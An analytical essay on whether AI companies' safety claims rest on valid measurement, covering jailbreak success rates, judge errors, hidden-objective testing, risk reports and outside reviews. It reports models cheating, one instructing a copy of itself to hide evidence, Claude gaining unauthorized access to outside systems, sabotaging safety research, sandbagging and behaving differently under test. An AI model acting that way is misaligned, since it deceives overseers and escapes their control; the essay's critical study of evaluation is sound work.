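System cards often report how frequently attacks get past a model's safeguards, and readers compare the rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. They require that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each estimate be accurate. Comparing three-year survival under an old medical treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail the first requirement, however many patients took part.

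Their main example is a study of Llama 2, a Meta model, that compared two jailbreaks. The new method, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, scored 0.89. The established method, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request, scored 0.31. But the researchers drew 392 responses per request for the new method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while they drew only one response per request for the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

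Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a version of Llama 2 the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean little, but much of the best jailbreak's apparent effectiveness seems to come from repetition.

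Anthropic's figure of 9.26% for successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding tasks is a rate per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. If some tasks are easier to attack than others, that 62% would be lower. A buyer who expects persistent attackers needs the success rate for repeated attempts, and can't calculate it from the rate for single attempts.

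A high success rate is poor evidence of danger when the requests themselves are not clearly harmful. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

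A third problem is the judge, usually another AI model, which decides whether an attack worked. On average,

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If its true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second, the measured success rates will still differ, at 46% and 60%.

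False positives distort a measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If one attack in a thousand succeeds and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the failures, about nine in ten recorded successes are false. Readers could correct for this if they knew the judge's error rates for each model, but jailbreak studies rarely report them. Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of models. In one study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

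These examples come from academic papers on older models. They show how comparisons can go badly wrong, but not how often companies' own comparisons do. A reader can check a particular card for the number of attempts, the requests and the judge's error rates.

### Showing that something is absent

A single successful attack proves that an attack can work, whatever the success rate. Proving that a model lacks a property is much harder. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that for some properties, tests of behavior can't prove it. Its central case is a hidden objective, a goal that a model conceals. A test can't distinguish a model that conceals a goal throughout from one that never had it, because both produce the same record.

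They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if it has either of two defects. The first is that an independent party can't reproducibly check the claim under comparable conditions. The second is that the structure of the evidence doesn't support the inference from the test results to the company's claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A claim that a model is safe has the first defect if it rests on a secret test. A claim that a model has no hidden goals has the second if it rests on a public test, even though anyone can repeat the test.

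Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests as sufficient for showing that an ability is present and for setting limits on bias or on errors under specified conditions, but not for showing that deception or hidden objectives are absent. Their position is less clear on claims that a dangerous ability is absent. They list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the things that behavioral tests can't verify, but also describe such tests as often adequate for narrow limits on capability. Many of the most important statements in system cards are claims that a dangerous ability is absent, such as Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold. Testers can try harder to elicit the ability, but that helps less if the model is deliberately underperforming.

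The argument is strongest if a model with a hidden goal never reveals it in tests, because even a million clean results would then be no evidence that the goal was absent. But if such a model revealed its goal in 5% of tests, it would pass 100 independent tests less than 1% of the time, so 100 clean results would be strong evidence that a model had no such goal. Tests of one model are not independent, though, since a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it. "Cannot verify" is too strong as a general rule, but a company that relies on clean results needs some reason to think that a deceptive model would have revealed its goal.

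METR reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides cheating, the model concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this fairly overt behavior, since worse tendencies would then probably show up too. METR could become more worried if future models displayed much less of it, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A cleaner result from the next model would therefore be ambiguous. METR adds that nobody can resolve this ambiguity with an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

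Evidence from inside the model might help, and Seth and Sankarapu recommend three kinds. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. Activation patching replaces part of that activity to see which components cause a behavior. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

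Those results are encouraging, but both depended on access that outside testers normally lack. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with a 1% error rate would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Researchers also train probes on known examples of deception, so a probe that finds nothing may have missed a different kind. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is a related one, that a probe's result may be reproducible without capturing what makes the model safe or unsafe. They would require all three kinds of evidence to agree.

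They also propose a trial in which a company would make a claim that a tester can check on examples the tester controls, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Ordinary tests already address this kind of claim about behavior, but the trial would add evidence about how the refusal works. A claim that the model has no hidden objective would be out of scope unless it came with such a check. The authors estimate that secure facilities can now run probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but still cannot do full patching on models above 405 billion. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask companies to prove narrower claims.

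The other half of their thesis, that laws now demand such proof, has weaker support. They classified 21 laws, policies and frameworks, but checked only four against the original text. They also acknowledge that a company can comply with California's law without closing the gap they describe.

### The evidential inversion

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) focus on the first defect, the lack of an independent check. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more when a claim matters more, but that the reverse is often true for claims about the safety of the most advanced models. They call this an "evidential inversion" and propose disclosure tiers for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

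They distinguish five types of claim:

| Type of claim | Example, in short | What readers usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model and the evaluation software |
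| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with weapons above the threshold | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

The missing material closely matches the six details a result needs, so the complaint is serious. (The first example is an odd choice, since HarmBench is a public set of prompts.) But the paper offers little evidence for the inversion. In a second table, Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as high for standard image-recognition results, moderate for capability benchmarks, low for safety evaluations, minimal for red-team summaries and near zero for conclusions about systemic risk. They don't describe a sample of claims, a coding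 procedure or a check on whether two raters would agree.

The paper cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100. This suggests that companies disclose little overall, but not that they disclose less as the stakes rise. The paper also describes the release of Claude Mythos Preview, where key parts of the risk report remained redacted despite unusually good cooperation with outsiders. That is a fair illustration, but it is only one case.

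The kinds of claim involved also explain part of the pattern. Rerunning a test can reproduce a benchmark score but not a conclusion such as "the model poses low risk", which would usually be a declaration even if the company published every prompt. Companies may also keep tests secret because the material is hazardous rather than because the claim is important, since tests of weapons knowledge are both highly consequential and risky to publish.

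METR's time horizon is a partial exception to the inversion. It informs some of the weightiest judgments about AI, yet METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, although it keeps some tasks private. This let outsiders like ErnestScribbler test its assumptions. But publishing a measurement doesn't make it valid. The 160 "harmful" prompts were also public, which let Chouldechova and colleagues show that many of them weren't harmful.

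A proper test of the inversion would start with a sample of claims from system cards and research papers. One group of readers would rate how important each claim is, and another, without seeing those ratings, would record which materials are available. Comparing claims about hazardous subjects with equally important claims about harmless ones would then show whether secrecy increases with a claim's importance or with the hazard of its subject.

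## Claims that rest on the company's word, and how they come to read like measurements

Companies make declarations mainly about what their test results mean, what they do internally, and how much risk remains overall. To check a judgment about test results, an outsider needs the results and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. Checking a report of internal practice requires logs, code or interviews with staff. An overall risk rating combines many such judgments and reports, so checking one means reconstructing the whole argument.

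### Judgments, practices and ratings

A typical judgment is that a model has not crossed a capability threshold. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote "we judge that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold". CBRN-4 was then the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making such weapons. In reporting on its o3 model the same year, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

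Anthropic based its judgment on mixed results. Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a suite of biology tasks. But in a trial with experts, it helped participants slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it still made errors that would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic gave more weight to the trial, which seems reasonable because a trial is closer to real use than a set of questions. It acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like".

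Reports of practice vary in how much an outsider can check. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explains how it stops attackers from using the model to leak data from, say, a user's email. After the model calls a connected service, "we switch browsing to only access cached copies of web pages", so the model can't send the data out through a live request. Someone with an account could test that. OpenAI adds that it has "implemented further mitigations" but doesn't describe them all, because attackers would benefit. The reason is sensible, but it leaves the claim unsupported. Anthropic writes that website operators can easily tell when its crawler has visited their pages, so they can check whether it follows their instructions, but not what Anthropic does with the data afterwards.

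A company can also be sincere about its own practices and still be wrong. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected this account. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

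Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The claim that there were no others rests on measurement, but its value depends on how many incidents the search would miss. If each incident had a 50% chance of being detected, the search would still find all four about 6% of the time.

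Ratings are the hardest to interpret. In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible", and OpenAI similarly described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". These phrases rank risks without giving their size. Two readers could both accept "very low" while thinking of probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

### Unexplained verdicts in 2025

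In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, read the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He judged that the results mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions. His main complaint was that the companies didn't explain how they got from their scores to those conclusions.

OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of o3. It described one test as saturated, and on the other three o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models fell short of the threshold, and it didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain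 what the thresholds on individual tests meant or which tests mattered to the decision.

The cybersecurity verdicts had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises, but didn't say what score would have been sufficient. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the exercises. For its tests on three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

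Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were testing their models badly and so underestimating them:

| Company | What the company reported | What a different method gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research | 0.51, when METR tested the same model |
| Google DeepMind | About 0.15 on its only test of AI research | About 0.72, when Google DeepMind allowed several attempts |
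| Meta | 5% on one set of cybersecurity tests | 100%, when other researchers improved the elicitation |

The gap between Anthropic's score and METR's was ten times the gap between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it.

Too little was public for a systematic study, so Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were striking, as he acknowledged. He did not show that the models were dangerous, and he accepted that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, even though Meta's tests couldn't have established this. His critique was of the published reasoning, and it was largely right about that.

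Later cards address some of these complaints. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, and used the highest score any of them achieved. It gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and reported that the model solved nearly all the challenges. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI give cut-offs for some tests, such as OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.75 for predicting how bat viruses enter cells. Anthropic now sometimes explains which evidence settled a decision, although that evidence isn't always a test.

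### Verdicts beside numbers

A number near a judgment can make the judgment look measured. The GPT-5 card has several examples, none of them especially blatant.

OpenAI used an AI model with web access to count factual errors in GPT-5's answers. To check this grader, it had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which gave it confidence in the grader. The 75% is a measurement, but the finding that the grader was usually right when people disagreed with it is a declaration, since OpenAI gives no count. OpenAI then reports that gpt-5-thinking's rate of factual errors was 65% lower than o3's. The grader's mistakes may not matter much to this comparison if it was equally accurate on both models, but someone has to show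 that it was.

In another passage, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on several categories of disallowed content, and that for three of them the drop wasn't statistically significant and "can be attributed to natural noise". The attribution to noise is OpenAI's interpretation of the test result, because a significance test shows only whether noise could explain a drop. With a small sample, a real decline can easily fail the test.

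OpenAI also used a judgment in place of a test. The gpt-5-thinking-pro version uses extra computing power to work on an answer in parallel. OpenAI decided that its safety results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for this version and didn't rerun those evaluations. OpenAI may be right, since the underlying model is the same, but a reader who sees pages of scores could easily assume they include the pro version.

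The wording can also understate a result. On jailbreak prompts about violence, o3 gave an unsafe answer 0.8% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.1%. OpenAI summarizes the whole jailbreak table by saying that gpt-5-thinking "generally performs on par" with o3. That is defensible, since both models score above 98% in every category, but an eightfold drop in the failure rate could matter to someone who handles millions of requests.

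### The staff survey behind Opus 4.6

Publishing a cut-off in advance works only until a model reaches it, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. A model crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, then called AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. No short test measures that directly, so Anthropic used shorter research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that does badly on them is clearly below the threshold, but a model that does well could be on either side.

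Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cut-offs, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic writes that it based the decision primarily on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 of its own employees. In Anthropic's summary, the question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level, remote-only research or engineering jobs at the company "given current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding". None of the 16 believed it could.

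"None of the 16" is a measurement of what staff believed. As evidence about the model it is 16 judgments, although it looks like a score of zero. The sample is small. If 17% of all Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random 16 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. The larger problem is that all of the researchers could have been wrong about the model, and asking every one of them would only have measured their opinion more precisely.

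The condition in the question also matters. In the next paragraph, Anthropic writes that models with highly effective scaffolding may be close to the threshold, and that some respondents felt this was already true of Opus 4.6 with powerful enough scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Anthropic's standard one. The unanimous answer therefore depended partly on how much people expected scaffolding to improve soon, which is lost when only the number is quoted.

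Anthropic's staff were well placed to answer because they know the job and could compare the model with people who do it, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. The design would have been stronger if Anthropic had put the same question to outside researchers with equal access, or had tested the model on some of the long tasks on which the judgment depended. Anthropic writes that it may build more such tasks, but that it also expects to rely more on expert judgment.

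The answer made little practical difference. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to meet its ASL-3 security standard and to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 was already under ASL-3. Anthropic had also promised, in the Opus 4.5 card, to write sabotage risk reports to the AI R&D-4 standard for more capable frontier models, so that it wouldn't have to depend on judgments like this one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the launch. If the 16 employees were wrong, the main consequence was that the report came out after the model did.

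Anthropic was also open about having made a judgment. It called the conclusion "our determination", explained that the benchmarks no longer settled the matter, and identified its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive as the people who decided. The card itself does not overstate the basis for the declaration, but anyone who repeated "0 of 16" as a test result would.

Another judgment in the card has a weaker basis. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyze the results. A model with hidden aims could have tampered with them. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals in the model. But these evaluations were one place such evidence would have appeared, so the argument is partly circular. Anthropic's other reason, that its usual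 training is unlikely to produce such goals, isn't circular, but it is also a declaration.

### Reassuring summaries

Companies can also give a misleading impression through where they place results, because most people who open a card of several hundred pages will read only the summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how open and checkable each was, but they didn't test the models.

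Simula's researchers found several results in the card that were worse than for earlier models. In tests by the UK government's AI safety institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to study its behavior. The model and its safeguards had also become less effective at blocking malicious instructions hidden in other content, and self-harm risks were handled less well. Anthropic reported all this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", in Simula's words. The researchers considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

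The criticism of the placement is fair. It is harder to judge how serious the decline was, because a sevenfold increase could be from 1% to 7% or from 0.01% to 0.07%. A summary that gave only the ratio might have alarmed readers as misleadingly as the actual one reassured them. Putting both rates next to the overall verdict would have been better.

In the abstract of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic called the model well-aligned, then disclosed increases in some misaligned behaviors, including the model's ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to take too much initiative when operating a computer. It added that "none rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". Anthropic doesn't say in the abstract what those levels are, though the wording suggests a comparison with a limit. Any company that releases a model after finding problems could truthfully write the same sentence.

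Simula also found that several of the strongest benchmark results couldn't be reproduced by outsiders, because the results depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. These results are still measurements, but readers have to trust that Anthropic ran the tests and reported the results correctly, so they are closer to declarations than the word "measurement" suggests. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

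Simula criticized Anthropic in particular for no longer disclosing certain details about test material that ended up in the training data. It also criticized the company for adding a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user, which makes any outside test harder to interpret. Even so, Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for its comparisons with competitors' models and for what it did disclose about contaminated data. It found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to the industry.

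### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's August risk report gives an unusually explicit argument for an overall rating. The rating concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims and lists eight pathways to harm, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself to outside computers and influencing decisions in major governments.

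For harm along these pathways, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across such a wide range of inputs that testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

remaining expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

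Anthropic fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Likely |

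Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to get around the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test them. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do poorly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on well-chosen occasions. If the models can hide misalignment, clean test results are much weaker evidence that they are aligned, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

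Anthropic's argument about safeguards has four steps: a model would probably have to try many times to do serious harm inside the company, many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the model. Each step sounds likely, but the argument needs all four to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. That could still fairly be called likely, but less so than any single step.

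thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog review that goes through the claims one by one, reproduces Anthropic's conclusion. The claims by themselves imply that the risk from these pathways is very low, but "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low". The rating in the previous risk report had been "very low", as Axios reported. In its September card Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about model behavior in cybersecurity tests. So Anthropic didn't arrive at "low" by measuring more harm. It trusted its own argument less and moved the rating up by one step.

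That was a reasonable response, because the incidents bear directly on the claim that Anthropic would notice. As thezvi points out, Anthropic discovered that models had had unintended internet access only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts. But the size of the adjustment is a judgment, since the formula gives no basis for deciding whether lost confidence should raise the rating by one step or two.

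thezvi also noticed that the final rating couldn't have been lower than "low" anyway. The eight pathways cover only misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic separately rates the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The most discussed number of steps in the report, the increase from "very low" to "low", therefore made less difference to the total than it seemed to.

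Some of the other claims have little support. Anthropic's case that context-dependent misalignment does little harm rests largely on experience with earlier models. Its claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain pervasive, undetected misalignment is hard to accept, because safeguards that work by detection would already have failed. thezvi rejects that claim and also doubts that ruling out eight listed pathways is much evidence about unlisted ones. Yet thezvi agrees with the overall rating of "low", since even someone who accepted every claim should allow for the argument being wrong. It is reasonable to accept a declared rating like this one while finding most of its stated support weak.

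Ratings from different documents may also cover different things. Anthropic's February rating of Opus 4.6 covered the possibility that a model would make innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations. The August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. The February rating of "very low but not negligible" therefore covers a broader danger than the August rating of "low", and Anthropic's concern may have increased more than the change in wording suggests.

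The argument is still much better than a bare rating. Because Anthropic numbered its claims and published a list of limitations, critics can say exactly which step they reject. But the formula makes the conclusion look calculated, and multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" is not arithmetic. The rating is still a declaration, however carefully Anthropic has organized the argument for it.

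### Precaution as a declaration

OpenAI clearly presented its precautionary classification of GPT-5 in biology and chemistry as a decision, which shows that a company can make a declaration without making it look like a measurement. "We have decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability", OpenAI wrote, and in the next sentence it said it did not "have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

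OpenAI's word is enough to establish that it made such a decision, but it wouldn't be enough to establish a claim about the model's abilities. If OpenAI wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and refuses some legitimate questions from biologists, whereas people could die if it wrongly treats a dangerous model as harmless. A company can therefore reasonably treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is uncertain.

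Still, readers don't learn from a precautionary classification how close the model is to the threshold, and the company has less reason to find out, since it has already taken the required steps. The claim that the safeguards are strong enough needs separate support. A company that assumes its model is at "High" must also conclude that it is below "Critical", and if that conclusion is wrong, the company has underestimated the risk.

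### The case for relying on judgment

Companies have good reasons for making declarations. Their most important thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, such as replacing a researcher or enabling an attack, and nobody can stage a real attack to test whether a model enables it. Anthropic writes that parts of its thresholds involve "fundamental epistemic uncertainty". The company also had a limited understanding of who might use a model to build a weapon and what help they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, and more tests wouldn't have filled that gap.

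Experts given the same evidence may also disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Secrecy is sometimes justified too, since publishing the one step a model got wrong about a pathogen could help someone make a weapon. But companies also withhold material that could help their competitors. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors might well endanger the public and would certainly be a problem for Anthropic, and a reader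 can't tell from the redaction which concern mattered more.

These reasons don't justify all the gaps. Anthropic could withhold a dangerous protocol and still publish the score at which it would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI could report how many of the disputed claims its grader got right, or how many outputs its researchers read before calling them low in severity, without helping an attacker or a competitor. Companies could just as safely publish much of what a reader needs to weigh a declaration, including who made the judgment, what question they answered, how many of them disagreed, and what evidence would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

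## Claims that rest on an outside body's word

The public can't check a company's judgment when the evidence for it is secret, but an outside body that agrees to confidentiality sometimes can. The value of its attestation depends on how much the body saw for itself and how much control the company had over what the body published.

### Testing, reviewing and checking

"External assessment" can mean three different kinds of work.

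| Kind of work | What the outsider sees | What it takes on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and actions, and sometimes its written reasoning | That the company supplied the right model and disclosed anything in its training that would distort the results | METR's tests of GPT-5 |
| Reviewing an argument | The company's case for a conclusion and some of the evidence behind it | That the company reported the evidence accurately and left out nothing important | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
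| Checking a procedure | Logs, internal tools, decisions and staff | That the records are complete and the period examined was typical | METR's work on companies' internal monitoring |

Each kind of check can miss problems that another would find. A test of the model would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers weren't running on conversations with contractors. A review of the company's February argument would have missed this too, because the argument listed the classifiers among the company's protections. To find the gap, someone had to check where the classifiers were running.

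Outsiders rarely do that kind of checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced models. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They concentrated on what models could do and tended to do, and paid little attention to companies' safeguards, governance or safety culture.

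The closest examples appear in METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises mainly tested whether the monitoring worked, and both found new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, the testers also learned that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) when the exercise began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its strongest models, a claim that rests on its own declaration until somebody checks it.

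Anthropic's August risk report includes a two-page review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Claude may have found real faults, but it is Anthropic's own product and the subject of the assessment, so its review can't count as outside attestation.

### The company's word inside an attestation

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. One worry was that the model might deliberately underperform, making its scores misleadingly low. An AI model was used to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and also exposed many cases of cheating.

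The method depends on the reasoning being a fairly accurate record of the model's thinking. If a company had trained a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, the transcripts would look clean, and an outsider might not be able to detect the training from them alone. To address such doubts, METR asked OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

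METR's report on GPT-5 is therefore an attestation that contains declarations. METR could vouch for the scores and the cheating it observed, but it relied partly on OpenAI's word that nothing about the model's training had distorted those observations. By the weakest-step rule, any conclusion that depends on the checklist is a declaration, even when it appears in METR's report.

METR was still right to ask OpenAI about its training. A company that doesn't mention a problem may only have forgotten to, but a false answer to a direct question is much harder to excuse. METR also disclosed that it used the checklist, so readers can separate what METR saw from what OpenAI told it.

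METR relied on a similar mixture for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested the companies' internal models, with access to the models' reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence, including the companies' answers to questionnaires. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over its content. METR said it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

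Companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice. This was a serious weakness, because the company with the worst evidence would have had the strongest reason to leave. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started. The right to leave quietly may have persuaded some companies to take part in a first attempt. METR could have reduced this problem by publishing how many companies started, without naming them.

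### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. In such reviews, METR judges the company's case about the risk rather than building its own, so it may never see evidence the company didn't think to include.

The first review of 2026, published in March, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) drew on public material, its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not yet released. Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted report, which included five non-public passages. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

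METR had more doubts about the argument. It disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect bad behavior. The model might behave better when it recognizes a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR had also noticed some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident in the final rating if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

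METR received one version of Anthropic's report on February 11 and a revised one on March 3, and published a separate review of each. It expected the public version to change to resemble the March one, but recommended that readers use the review of the February version, because that review judged the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is useful because it lets readers see how good the argument was before an outsider criticized it.

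METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the part of the February risk report about models automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but METR didn't think the report adequately supported this. Much of the argument depended on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and unhelpfully framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

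Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 16 people, like the one in the Opus 4.6 card, one answer is about 6% of the total. The error probably didn't change the conclusion, but readers of the public report could not have found it because they saw only Anthropic's summary of the answers.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument rested mainly on whether the model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced researchers, and that this could contribute to the same danger.

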